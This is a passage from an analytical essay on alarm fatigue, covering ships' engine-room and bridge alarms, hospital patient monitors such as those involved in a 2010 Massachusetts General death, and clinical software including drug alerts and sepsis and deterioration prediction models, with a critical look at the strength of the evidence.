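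The hourly rates are a better guide to what the crews heard than the headline figure of more than 40 million "alarm events". Spread over some 2,000 days, that figure comes to about 20,000 a day, but the busiest cruise ships averaged about 2,600 alarms a day, so most of the 40 million must be other entries in the alarm logs.

Officers on the ship with 105 alarms an hour had estimated only 22. They may have stopped noticing the rest, as habituation would predict, or counted only those that seemed to matter. In either case, a crew's estimate of how many alarms it gets can be far too low.

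During one cruise ship's departure, observers saw 42 alarms, and the watchkeeper silenced 34 of them as repeated, irrelevant or illogical. The ship's log recorded 106 alarms. Some of the other 64 went unnoticed because they came at the same moment as another alarm. The watchkeeper had silenced others earlier without acknowledging them, which stopped them from sounding again. Silencing an alarm can therefore remove later warnings, even if it was the right decision at the time.

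Many ships leave the engine room unattended at night so that engineers can sleep. On such ships in the study, alarms interrupted 63% of rest periods between 10 pm and 6 am. The lost sleep presumably makes engineers slower to respond the next day.

The evidence from ships' bridges is thinner. MarineLink's *Alarm Fatigue Taskforce Established* (2024) cites an earlier Lloyd's Register report, which found that bridge alarms per hour in the open sea had almost tripled in nearly two decades, rising by 197%. In a survey from 2017 and 2018 described in Maritime Professional's *Survey*, 45% of seafarers agreed that frequent bridge alarms are often silenced. Agreement was 60% among third officers, the most junior of the four ranks listed, and 44% among captains. Junior officers may silence more alarms or be more willing to admit that it happens.

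Bridges have had an international standard for managing alerts since 2010, but engine rooms have no equivalent. NSIA recommended one after the Viking Sky blackout. In January 2026 the issue came before a subcommittee of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency that regulates shipping, and member states began setting up a group to work on a standard, according to The Mission to Seafarers' *Lloyd's Register brings alarm management strategies to the IMO*. The growth in bridge alarms suggests a standard won't be enough if older ships keep their old equipment or if nobody checks the number of alarms at sea.

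### Whether fewer alarms mean fewer accidents

Crews can quickly reduce the number of alarms. On one large cruise ship, Lloyd's Register and the crew started with the ten most frequent alarms and cut alarms by 21% in the first week. Later work cut them by a further 27%. They corrected badly installed valves, replaced faulty sensors and tuned existing systems, without buying new technology. On a second cruise ship, alarms fell by 32% in seven days.

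Lloyd's Register equates the 21% with 101,925 alarms over six months on the first ship, which implies a starting rate of about 2,700 a day. Cutting that by nearly half leaves about 1,400 a day, or 58 an hour, which is still almost ten times the target for one operator.

Replacing a faulty sensor removes false alarms without the extra misses that a stricter threshold can cause. Both changes lower the total number of alarms, so a manager who sees only the total can't tell which one the crew made. A target for alarm rates could therefore reward a crew for setting a stricter threshold when it should have replaced the sensor.

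The figures from the two cruise ships are counts of alarms, so they do not show whether crews responded faster or had fewer accidents. Lloyd's Register also has an interest in promoting such reviews because it sells them, as its *Alarm management* makes clear. It is reasonable to infer that a less overloaded crew will respond better, particularly after Milford Haven, where operators could not have kept up with the alarms however hard they tried. The inference is less certain for a crew that already recognises and dismisses its nuisance alarms at a glance.

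Accidents are too rare for researchers to settle the question easily. Suppose that missed alarms cause one serious accident in every 100 ship-years and that a review halves the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow about 4,700 ship-years with the review and another 4,700 without it. The study of 11 ships covered about five and a half ship-years. Hospitals face a similar problem when they try to show that quieter wards are safer.

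Researchers could get an answer sooner with a simulator. They could put engineers through a blackout like the Viking Sky's, half with the ship's original alarms and half with the revised ones, and time how long each engineer takes to find the low oil level and start refilling the tanks. The test should also include a fault whose alarm the review removed or delayed. Otherwise, the quieter control room could look safer than it is.

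## Patient monitors on hospital wards

In January 2010, an 89-year-old patient at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston died after his heart slowed over about 20 minutes and then stopped. His monitor signalled the slowing, but none of the ten nurses on duty could recall hearing the alarm or seeing the accompanying messages.

### Two beeps at the nurses' station

In *Did you hear an alarm?*, Bryan, Hopkins and Holden (2012) describe an investigation by the hospital where they all worked. The patient was a man recovering from abdominal surgery who was due to have a permanent pacemaker fitted the next day. The monitors gave three loud, high-pitched beeps for a crisis, such as a stopped heart; two lower beeps for a warning; and a single tone for an advisory.

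The log at the central nurses' station showed two warnings for this patient, both of which made the same two beeps. The first was for low oxygen. The second was for a slow heart rate and went on for a long time.

The crisis alarm never sounded, because somebody had switched it off for this patient at the central station. The investigators could not find out who had done it or when. The sound on his bedside monitor was off too.

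Kowalczyk (2011) reported in The Boston Globe that the ten nurses could not recall the beeps at the station or the messages scrolling across three hallway signs. Federal inspectors concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death, according to HealthLeaders' *Alarm fatigue linked to patient's death at Massachusetts General Hospital* (2010).

### Why nobody came

There is some evidence of habituation. Nurses on the unit told state investigators that hearing alarms all day had desensitised them. The warning about the man's heart also made the same sound as his earlier oxygen alarm. The crisis alarm's different sound might have regained their attention, but that alarm was off.

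The inspectors' reasoning was partly circular, though. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) quotes a passage in which they treated the nurses' failure to recall the alarms as a sign of alarm fatigue. Nurses who could not hear the beeps over the noise of the ward would also have had nothing to recall. The hospital's chief nurse said that staff could not always hear alarms when a unit was very busy (Kowalczyk, 2010, *Heart alarm was off; device issues spotlight a growing national problem*). A nurse might also have heard the beeps, assumed they were about oxygen again and forgotten them by the time of the interview.

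The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is weaker. Kathryn Pelczarski of ECRI, a non-profit that studies medical devices, told Kowalczyk about units where all the nurses were responsible for every alarm and assumed "someone else will get that alarm". She was speaking of hospitals in general. At Massachusetts General, every nurse interviewed denied hearing the warning, so there is no direct evidence that anyone heard it and left it to a colleague. Sharing the station could still have made each nurse listen less carefully, as people in the Berlin control-room experiments checked less when they had a partner.

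All ten nurses missing the alarm could have been a coincidence, rather than the result of a common cause such as low volume or a sound that everyone had learned to ignore. If each nurse had independently had a 30% chance of noticing the alarm, the chance that all ten would miss it would have been about 3%. With so many alarms in so many hospitals, some coincidences this unlikely will happen, and the Globe would not have written about an alarm that a nurse answered.

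The equipment settings are the best-documented cause. Bryan and colleagues report that staff did not know anyone could switch off the crisis alarm. The hospital had installed the system eight months earlier. The screens showed a message that the alarms were off, but nobody recognised what it meant. The chief nurse suggested that someone might have meant to pause the alarm during an earlier emergency. The hospital did not believe that anyone had turned it off to stop the noise.

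The nurses were therefore relying on the absence of an alarm, which was no sign that the man was safe. The crisis alarm might not have saved him, since it would have sounded only once his heart rhythm became immediately dangerous. The two beeps came earlier, when there was more time to help him.

Other deaths show a similar mixture of causes. With help from ECRI, the Globe reviewed manufacturers' reports on 216 deaths across the United States between 2005 and mid-2010 that involved problems with monitor alarms. Kowalczyk gives the following breakdown:

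- In 49 cases, the hospital said there had been no warning, but the monitor's log showed that it had worked. The volume was often too low to hear.
- In 40 cases, the alarm did not sound, usually because staff had not programmed it properly or turned it on.
- In 25 cases, staff silenced the alarm, either deliberately or by accident.
- In nearly 100 cases, the manufacturer could not establish what had gone wrong or was still investigating.

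Manufacturers have an interest in blaming staff, so these figures may understate faults in the machines. A separate analysis of 35 deaths in Pennsylvania attributed nine to alarm fatigue, but an ECRI analyst said it was unclear whether a faster response would have saved the patients, many of whom were old and extremely ill.

### How many alarms are false

Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The units treated 461 patients that month. Their monitors produced 381,560 audible alarms, or 187 a day for each occupied bed, as well as about 2.2 million silent text messages. At that rate, a nurse looking after two patients would hear an alarm about every four minutes.

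Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm against the recorded heart signals, blood pressure and medical records, and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient accounted for 45% of these alarms, but even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. Alarms for these six rhythms made up only about 3% of the audible alarms, so the 88.8% figure doesn't describe the rest.

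The share of true alarms varied widely:

| Alarm | Sound | Alarms checked | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers and stops pumping) | Three beeps | 158 | 68% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | Three beeps | 792 | 33% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from the lower chambers) | Three beeps | 3,861 | 13% |
| Pause (no beat for three seconds) | Two beeps | 2,239 | 12% |
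| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Two beeps | 4,361 | 5% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a slow rhythm from the lower chambers) | Two beeps | 1,260 | 3% |

A nurse down the corridor can tell alarms apart only by their beeps. Overall, three-beep alarms were true 18% of the time and two-beep alarms 7% of the time. Alarms for ventricular fibrillation were usually right, but they sounded the same as a far less accurate type of alarm that went off 24 times as often. A distinct sound would have made them much easier to believe.

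Many true alarms required no action. Accelerated ventricular rhythm set off 4,361 alarms, a third of those the researchers checked. Guidelines recommend no treatment for this rhythm, so all of these alarms were either false or a nuisance. They were audible because the hospital had changed the manufacturer's default, which was a silent message.

A few of the same alarms signaled emergencies. The monitors gave 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which the guidelines support treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

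### Timing nurses on video

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, measured how quickly nurses responded to alarms. They put up to six cameras in patients' rooms at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children over 210 hours. They called an alarm actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, about 13% were actionable in intensive care and 1% on an ordinary ward.

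The researchers timed responses only when no clinician was in the room, and stopped the clock when the nurse came in or looked through a window or door. The median response time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward.

Bonafide and colleagues also counted the non-actionable alarms that the same child's monitor had produced in the previous two hours, and grouped the counts as fewer than 30, 30 to 79, and 80 or more. Nurses responded more slowly in each higher group. We would expect this from habituation, but the study had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or how ill the children were.

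Slow responses could also cause high alarm counts, because a loose sensor keeps triggering alarms until someone fixes it. And since the count covered only one child's alarms, a nurse may have learned that this child's monitor was unreliable, rather than habituated to the sound. Comparing the effect of alarms from her other patients would help distinguish these explanations, because if she had habituated to the sound, those alarms should slow her down too.

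A larger study followed, which Bonafide, Localio and colleagues (2017) reported in *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms*. It covered 38 nurses and 100 children on one ward over 551 hours. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, or one in 235, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Study* notes. This time the researchers could adjust for several factors at once, and the number of recent non-actionable alarms no longer had a detectable association with response time. Other factors did:

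| Comparison | Adjusted median response, in minutes |
|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm, or any other alarm | 1.2 or 10.4 |
| Nurse with one patient, or with two or more | 3.5 or 10.6 |
| Nurse with less than a year's experience, or with more | 4.4 or 8.8 |
| Earlier alarm for this child had needed intervention, or had not | 5.5 or 10.7 |
| Child in the complex care service, or in general paediatrics | 5.3 or 11.1 |
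| Family absent, or present | 6.3 or 11.7 |
| Second hour of the shift, or eighth | 6.1 or 14.1 |

The first row shows that nurses reached children with apparently lethal rhythms about nine times as fast as others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had stopped noticing alarms. The effect of an earlier intervention also seems to reflect nurses' judgement, because a child who has already needed help is more likely to need it again.

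Response times grew by about 15% with each hour of the shift. Habituation could explain this if attention recovered overnight, as it did in the study of computer warnings, but physical fatigue or a nurse's growing confidence that her patients were stable could also explain it. New nurses responded faster. They may have habituated less, or they may not yet have known which alarms could wait.

*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses at a German university hospital, found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. If repeated exposure over weeks were the main problem, the nurses who worked more days should have reported more fatigue. But a questionnaire measures how nurses feel about alarms, and nurses who no longer notice them may not feel bothered.

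Nurses with only one patient responded three times as fast as nurses with more. Undivided responsibility may have helped, but they also had fewer other tasks and probably less far to walk. The effect of families is more likely to involve diffusion of responsibility. A nurse may assume that a parent at the bedside will call if something is wrong. This can be reasonable, since a parent can see whether a child is blue or has just kicked off a sensor. But in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, a study of newborn intensive care, many nurses said they responded faster when parents were present, though their answers may reflect what they thought they ought to do.

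### When a slow response is a good one

Nurses could not run to every alarm, so a median response of ten minutes is less alarming than it sounds. The filmed children's monitors averaged 21 alarms an hour, and a nurse with three such patients would get 64. Answering them would take up much of her time, even at one minute each and leaving out those that sounded while she was already in the room. A nurse who has just seen a child feeding happily and knows that the sensor is loose is right to finish giving another patient's medicine before answering that child's alarm.

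In *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), observers followed nurses and recorded how they dealt with alarms. The nurses relied on what they knew about the patient and the situation, and few of their responses led to treatment. This supports the view that they were using judgement. However, the observers counted only alarms that the nurse mentioned aloud, so they would have missed any she had stopped noticing. The study therefore can't show how often habituation replaced judgement.

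Knowledge of a patient also goes out of date. On the morning he died, the man in Boston walked in the hallway with a nurse's help, and his family visited less than an hour before staff found him. A nurse who knew him well had good reason to think he was fine. Staff have the most reason to dismiss an alarm when it contradicts what they believe, which is also when the alarm is most useful.

Nurses can't check an alarm as easily as air-traffic controllers can. The central station in Boston showed the patient's heart rhythm among many others, and a nurse in another patient's room would have had to leave to look at it. On the Philadelphia ward in the 2015 study, nurses' phones showed only a room number and the word "monitor". A quick way to check alarms from anywhere on the ward would let nurses judge them using current information.

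### Whether quieter monitors protect patients

Within a day of the death, Massachusetts General had inspected its 1,100 heart monitors and disabled the off switch for the crisis alarm. It later set a minimum volume, installed more speakers and signs, and trained staff. It also assigned a nurse to watch the central monitors on each unit, which made one person responsible for the alarms, as a duty rota does in the volunteer's dilemma.

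The hospital also ran a campaign with the slogan "Every Alarm Warrants Action". Nurses in a unit like those in San Francisco could not act on every alarm, and trying to would leave them less time for patients who need care. The hospital made the advice more realistic by adjusting some default settings to reduce nuisance alarms and writing standards for deciding each day whether a patient still needed a monitor. Bryan and colleagues list these changes but give no figures for whether patients came to less harm afterwards.

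Boston Medical Center, another hospital in the city, did measure harm. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen and colleagues, 2014) describes how staff on one cardiology ward widened the limits for heart-rate alarms and let nurses adjust them for individual patients. They also upgraded warnings about slow and fast heart rates to crisis alarms, which sounded until somebody dealt with them. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000.

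The wider limits account for part of the fall in alarms. Making the alarms more insistent may also have contributed, because a nurse who can't leave an alarm to stop by itself has a reason to correct a limit that doesn't suit her patient. The change also addressed a weakness that contributed to the death at Massachusetts General, where the alarm for a dangerously slow heart rate sounded the same as the one for low oxygen.

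Whalen and colleagues reported no harm from missed heart problems and half as many emergency calls for patients whose heart or breathing had stopped. The drop in calls is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a short before-and-after comparison on a single ward, where such calls are rare. A fall from four to two, for example, could easily be chance.

A unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore cut its alarms from about 300 to 100 per patient per day, according to The Boston Globe's *‘Alarm fatigue’ a factor in 2nd death*. The figures don't measure harm to patients. Maria Cvach, who worked on alarm safety there, said "We still haven't conquered the problem," pointing out that a nurse with three patients still faces 300 alarms a day.

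Hospitals can also program a monitor to wait briefly before it sounds, so that a reading has time to return to normal. Ruskin and Bliss cite a study in which a short delay for readings just outside the limits cut false alarms by 74%, though this figure, too, measures only the number of alarms. A delay works like a stricter threshold, but it makes some true alarms sound later.

How much a delayed alarm matters depends on how quickly the condition can kill. In one of the San Francisco units, the monitors gave 6,196 alarms for a change in the heart signal that can mean the heart muscle isn't getting enough blood. The change counts as a sign of this only if it lasts at least a minute, and 91% of the alarms were shorter. A one-minute delay would have removed nearly all the useless alarms and delayed the rest by a minute.

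Delaying ventricular tachycardia alarms by 30 seconds would be riskier. It would have removed 156 of the 168 true alarms, all 156 of which needed no treatment under the guidelines, and probably many false ones. But it would have delayed help in the 12 life-threatening episodes. If nurses take 72 seconds to reach a patient with a lethal rhythm, as they did in Philadelphia, another 30 seconds makes the wait about 40% longer.

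Fewer alarms might make up for such a delay by speeding up nurses' responses. This is uncertain because the link between recent alarms and slower responses disappeared in the larger of the Philadelphia studies. Fewer alarms would still save nurses time and let patients sleep.

A trial that measured deaths or cardiac arrests would have to be very large. In San Francisco, 17 of the 461 patients (3.7%) had a cardiac or respiratory arrest during the month. If a better alarm system prevented one in ten of these arrests, researchers would need about 39,000 patients with the new system and 39,000 with the old one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those five units would need about seven years to recruit each group.

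As on ships, a simulator could show much sooner whether people respond faster to the alarms that remain. A ward could connect one to the monitor of an empty bed, produce an unannounced low-heart-rate alarm before and after changing the default settings, and time how long someone takes to come. Staff would need to call off the test at once if a real emergency occurred, and run such tests sparingly, because each one is also a false alarm.

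## Clinical software that predicts and warns

Some hospital software uses the electronic record to warn of problems that may happen later, such as a reaction between two drugs or a collapse in the next few hours, whereas a heart monitor reports a patient's current condition. These warnings often appear while a clinician is doing other work, and she can usually dismiss one with a click.

### Overriding drug warnings

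When a doctor prescribes on a computer, the software checks the order against the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results, and displays an alert if it finds a conflict. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts, meaning they prescribed the drug anyway.

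Overriding a drug interaction alert can be the right decision. The patient may have taken the two drugs together for years, or the doctor may already plan to check for side effects with blood tests. The software often lacks this information because nobody has entered it in a form it can use.

*Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) rated 53% of overrides as appropriate. Doctors overrode 77% of allergy warnings and 78% of warnings about drugs or doses that might not suit a patient's kidneys. But 92% of the allergy overrides were rated appropriate, compared with 12% of the kidney overrides. A hospital that looked only at override rates would miss this difference.

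Doctors can also learn from one another to ignore alerts. PSNet describes a teenager in hospital who received 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic, largely because colleagues had told the doctor to "just ignore the alerts". That advice would have been right for most alerts, but it could lead doctors to ignore them before they had seen enough to become habituated or lose trust.

PSNet notes that software developers have been reluctant to remove poor alerts because a patient harmed without a warning might sue them. Developers lose little if a doctor wastes time on a useless alert, so they have a reason to include too many.

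### Workload or repetition

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for ignored alerts: overload, from too much work or too many uninformative alerts, and desensitisation, which here means much the same as habituation. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, who received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

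The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders but almost none of the drug alerts. Acceptance of drug alerts could hardly fall further, so the reminders are more informative. The table shows how acceptance of reminders varied between clinicians, adjusted for the other factors.

| Difference between clinicians | Difference in the rate of accepting reminders |
|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
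| Share of repeated reminders 5 percentage points higher | 10% lower |
| 100 more visits a year | 1% higher (not significant) |
| One more drug alert per visit | 91% higher |

A reminder counted as repeated if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. Repeats made up 26% of the typical clinician's reminders, and between 17% and 35% for the middle half of clinicians. By these estimates, a clinician with 35% repeats would accept about a third fewer reminders than one with 17%.

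Ancker and colleagues used repeated alerts as a proxy for uninformative ones because reading a million alerts was not feasible. Under this interpretation, clinicians ignored repeats because they had little to learn from them. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the first reminder, compared with 52% when they had accepted it.

Low acceptance may also cause repeated reminders. If a clinician overrides a vaccination reminder, the vaccination is still due and the reminder may return at the next visit. Clinicians who accept few reminders would then receive more repeats, even if repetition had no effect on how they respond.

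The finding about workload is weak because yearly visits partly depend on how many days someone works, so a part-time doctor may see few patients a year and still be rushed at every appointment. The result for drug alerts also goes against a simple overload explanation, though Ancker and colleagues suspect it reflects something they did not measure, such as how many drugs patients were taking.

The study tracked acceptance of six new reminders month by month to test for desensitisation. Only one, for flu vaccination in people over 65, showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall, and many of the patients who came later in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere.

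This is evidence against a slow decline, but monthly averages would miss a fast one. In the brain-scanning research on computer warnings, the response dropped after a single repetition. These clinicians also received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have habituated to the format before the new reminders appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

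Timing may also matter. Most of the reminders in New York appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared at that moment, because they had opened the record to do something else.

### Epic's first sepsis model

Some software uses machine learning to predict which patients will become seriously ill. It is often used to predict sepsis, in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Early antibiotics can save the patient's life, but the first signs are easy to mistake for those of other illnesses.

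Epic Systems, which makes electronic record software for many US hospitals, supplied a model that gave each patient a sepsis score. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of those stays.

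The model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis. Of the flagged patients, 12% had sepsis, so clinicians who checked each patient only once would still have to examine about eight to find one case. If they re-examined patients every time the score crossed the threshold, looking for sepsis that would develop within the next four hours, they would need 109 examinations for each case.

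Even a correct alert is useless if the doctors have already acted. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged had not received antibiotics promptly, so an alert could have sped up treatment for about one in 38 of all the patients it flagged.

A later study from the same university, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), found that the model appeared much more accurate when the evaluation included its scores from late in the hospital stay. Before doctors had ordered a blood culture, which they do when they suspect a serious infection, the model did about as well as chance. Its scores may have partly reflected what the doctors already suspected.

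Epic revised the model in 2022, so the Michigan figures describe only the earlier version. According to *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, by Casey Ross of the health news site STAT, the company changed the model's data and its definition of when sepsis begins, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data.

Even the first version may have been useful in some settings. In a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) displayed its alerts to doctors and pharmacists for some of 598 patients and withheld them for the rest. Patients whose alerts were visible received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the other patients. Such a model can help more easily in an emergency department because many patients there have just arrived and no doctor has assessed them yet.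 Alerting pharmacists as well as doctors may also have helped.

### An alert that a clinician confirms

Johns Hopkins University developed another sepsis model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Its alerts go to the clinicians treating the patient. One of them has to open the alert, judge whether the patient has sepsis, and confirm or dismiss the alert. The response therefore depends on one clinician opening the alert and making the right decision.

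In a 2022 study of five hospitals, Henry and colleagues found that a sepsis alert system identified 82% of 9,805 sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of all alerts and confirmed 38% of those. They were more likely to respond if they had used the system before, whereas habituation would have made them less likely to. But this may be because clinicians who found the alerts helpful kept using them.

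*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams et al., 2022) examined deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before they received any antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

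All of these patients had an alert, so the study compares fast and slow responses rather than care with and without alerts. Clinicians who respond quickly may also give better care in other ways, or work on wards with more staff. Diagnoses are easier to confirm in patients with typical symptoms, who may also be easier to treat.

Suppose well-staffed wards lose 14% of their sepsis patients and understaffed wards lose 20%, and the alert makes no difference on either. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of alerts on the well-staffed wards and 40% on the understaffed ones. If both kinds of ward have equal numbers of patients, the death rate is 16% among patients with prompt confirmation and 18.5% among the others. The alert would appear to save 2.5 patients in every 100, and adjusting for how ill the patients were would not remove that gap.

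*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) has the same problem. Among 2,906 patients who triggered an alert, it compared those whom clinicians reassessed or treated within 24 hours with the rest. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group (about 15 patients) and 2.07% of the second (about 31). Patients whose hearts stopped before a clinician had reviewed them could have been counted in the second group, which would make prompt review look more protective than it was.

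These results are compatible with a real benefit, because early antibiotics help patients with sepsis, but the studies can't show how much of the difference came from the alert.

### A colour in the record

The CONCERN system displays a green, yellow or red risk level in the patient's record without interrupting anyone. According to Liu, it calculates the level from the content of nurses' notes and data about how they document care. For example, a worried nurse may check a patient's temperature more often than the schedule requires, or add a comment in the middle of the night.

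The system therefore relies on a bedside nurse noticing something. It lets doctors see signs of her concern without her calling them. No particular person is responsible for responding to the yellow or red mark, and there is nothing to confirm or dismiss, so the record may not show whether anyone considered it.

CONCERN has stronger evidence behind it than TREWS, although a mark that everyone can see and nobody is responsible for would seem to invite diffusion of responsibility. Researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 patients, to use the system or continue with usual care. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients, NEJM Journal Watch reports. Liu gives the adjusted reduction in the risk of death at any given moment as 35.6%.

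Randomisation avoids the problem of the prompt clinician. Each unit's patients counted towards its result whether or not anyone looked at the colour, and attentive staff were about equally likely to be in either group. Rossetti and colleagues, who ran the trial, found that unplanned transfers to intensive care were about 25% more likely in units with the system, which suggests that staff acted on the information.

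The trial doesn't show that a silent display works better than an alert, because no group had the same predictions delivered as interruptions. Diffusion of responsibility may still have weakened the response. If so, making a named person responsible for each red mark could have increased the benefit.

### A message to the rapid response team

Many hospitals have a rapid response team, a group with critical care skills that ward staff can call when a patient is getting worse, but staff don't always call. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* argues that a common factor in failures to help such patients is reliance on individual bedside staff to raise the alarm.

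RWJBarnabas Health, a group of New Jersey hospitals, had its software notify the team directly. The group used the Epic Deterioration Index, which scores a patient's risk from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the group chose to alert the team rather than the bedside nurse or attending doctor to reduce their administrative work and avoid delays. When a score reaches the red zone, at about 60 out of 100, team members receive a text message giving the main reason.

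The software recalculates the scores every 15 minutes, so it could send the same warning repeatedly. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes rules that prevent this. The team receives no message if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has triggered another rapid response or sepsis alert in the previous six hours.

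Nahass and colleagues published the results in the journal NEJM AI in July 2026. They compared 23,132 high-risk patients treated before or after the change at 11 hospitals. The team was activated in 37.5% of stays after the change, up from 25.3%, and mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

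Some of the fall in mortality probably reflects a difference in the patients. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures, but by 18% after adjustment for risk. An 18% reduction in the odds would lower mortality from 23.1% to about 19.8%, a fall of 3.3 percentage points instead of the raw 4.5.

Extra visits by the team are unlikely to account for even that smaller fall. About 12 more stays per 100 included an activation, and more than one in four of those activations would have had to save a life to prevent 3.3 deaths. It is more plausible that the team also reached other patients sooner, and that some of the benefit did not come from the messages.

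The hospitals made other changes at the same time. Rutgers Health says the benefit probably came from a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the team. Andy Anderson, who co-wrote the study, says in *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker* (Southwick, 2026) that the hospitals also standardised their teams so that a full one was available around the clock. Having a full team at all hours could save lives even if ward staff still had to phone for help. A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the messages drove the reduction in deaths, although Pennic writes that the study "proved" this.

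The definition of a high-risk patient may have added to the effect. If trained staff check vital signs more often, they will record more brief dips, and more patients who were going to recover anyway may count as high-risk. Mortality in that group would then fall even if no additional patients survived.

### Moving the first decision away from the bedside

The three systems differ in who has to act first and in how researchers tested them.

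| System | First step that depends on a person | Comparison | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | A treating clinician opens the alert and confirms it | Alerts confirmed within three hours or not | 3.3 points lower with prompt confirmation, adjusted |
| CONCERN | A nurse notices a change; a colleague then notices the colour | Units randomised to the system or usual care | 0.55% with the system, 0.95% without |
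| RWJBarnabas | A team member reads the message and decides whether to go | Before and after the change | 18.6% after, 23.1% before |

The mortality figures can't be used to rank the systems, because they describe different patients. The figures for TREWS cover people with sepsis, those for CONCERN cover everyone on the units, and those for RWJBarnabas cover only the patients with the highest scores. The predictions also differ in accuracy. Before the change, nearly a quarter of the high-risk patients at RWJBarnabas died, so a red alert there was far more informative than one from Epic's first sepsis model. Whoever received it might have responded well.

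Automatic notification increased activations of the team by about half. This is stronger evidence about what people did than the mortality figures are about lives saved. But even with the messages, more than 60% of high-risk stays had no recorded activation. The rules that hold back messages may explain some of these, and in other cases team members may have decided that the patient didn't need a visit. Someone still had to make the first decision, but the hospitals had moved it to people whose job was to respond.

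Hospitals can add a check before that decision. At Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California, remote nurses reviewed the records of flagged patients and passed their findings to the rapid response team (HealthDay, 2020). Researchers compared everyone who reached the alert threshold while the system was running with similar patients at hospitals where it was not. Mortality within 30 days was 16% lower, in relative terms, where the system was running. Counting everyone who reached the threshold avoids the main flaw of the TREWS comparison, though the hospitals may have differed in other ways. The remote nurses spare the team some false alarms, but each flagged patient then also depends on a nurse's attention.

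Other trials suggest that the first decision can stay with the treating doctor. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a randomised trial of warnings based on heart recordings, with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. In the group where physicians received the warnings, 3.6% of patients died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% in the other group.

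Bringing in a specialist doesn't guarantee a benefit either. ACDIS's *AI-triggered nephrology consult fails to prevent acute kidney injury in trial* describes a trial with 180 patients. In one group, a prediction of kidney injury triggered a visit from a kidney specialist, and in the other the patient's own doctors had to ask for one. Kidney injury developed in 42% of the first group and 36% of the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A prompt visit helps little if the specialist has nothing useful to add. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

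*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* is the closest comparison with New Jersey. It tested the same Epic index, but the alerts went to the ward. In four units of one hospital, nurses and doctors responded to the alerts together. The study compared patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who should have been about equally ill. According to The Hospitalist, the alert reduced the rate of escalations, such as team activations and transfers to intensive care, by 10.4 percentage points but did not reduce mortality.

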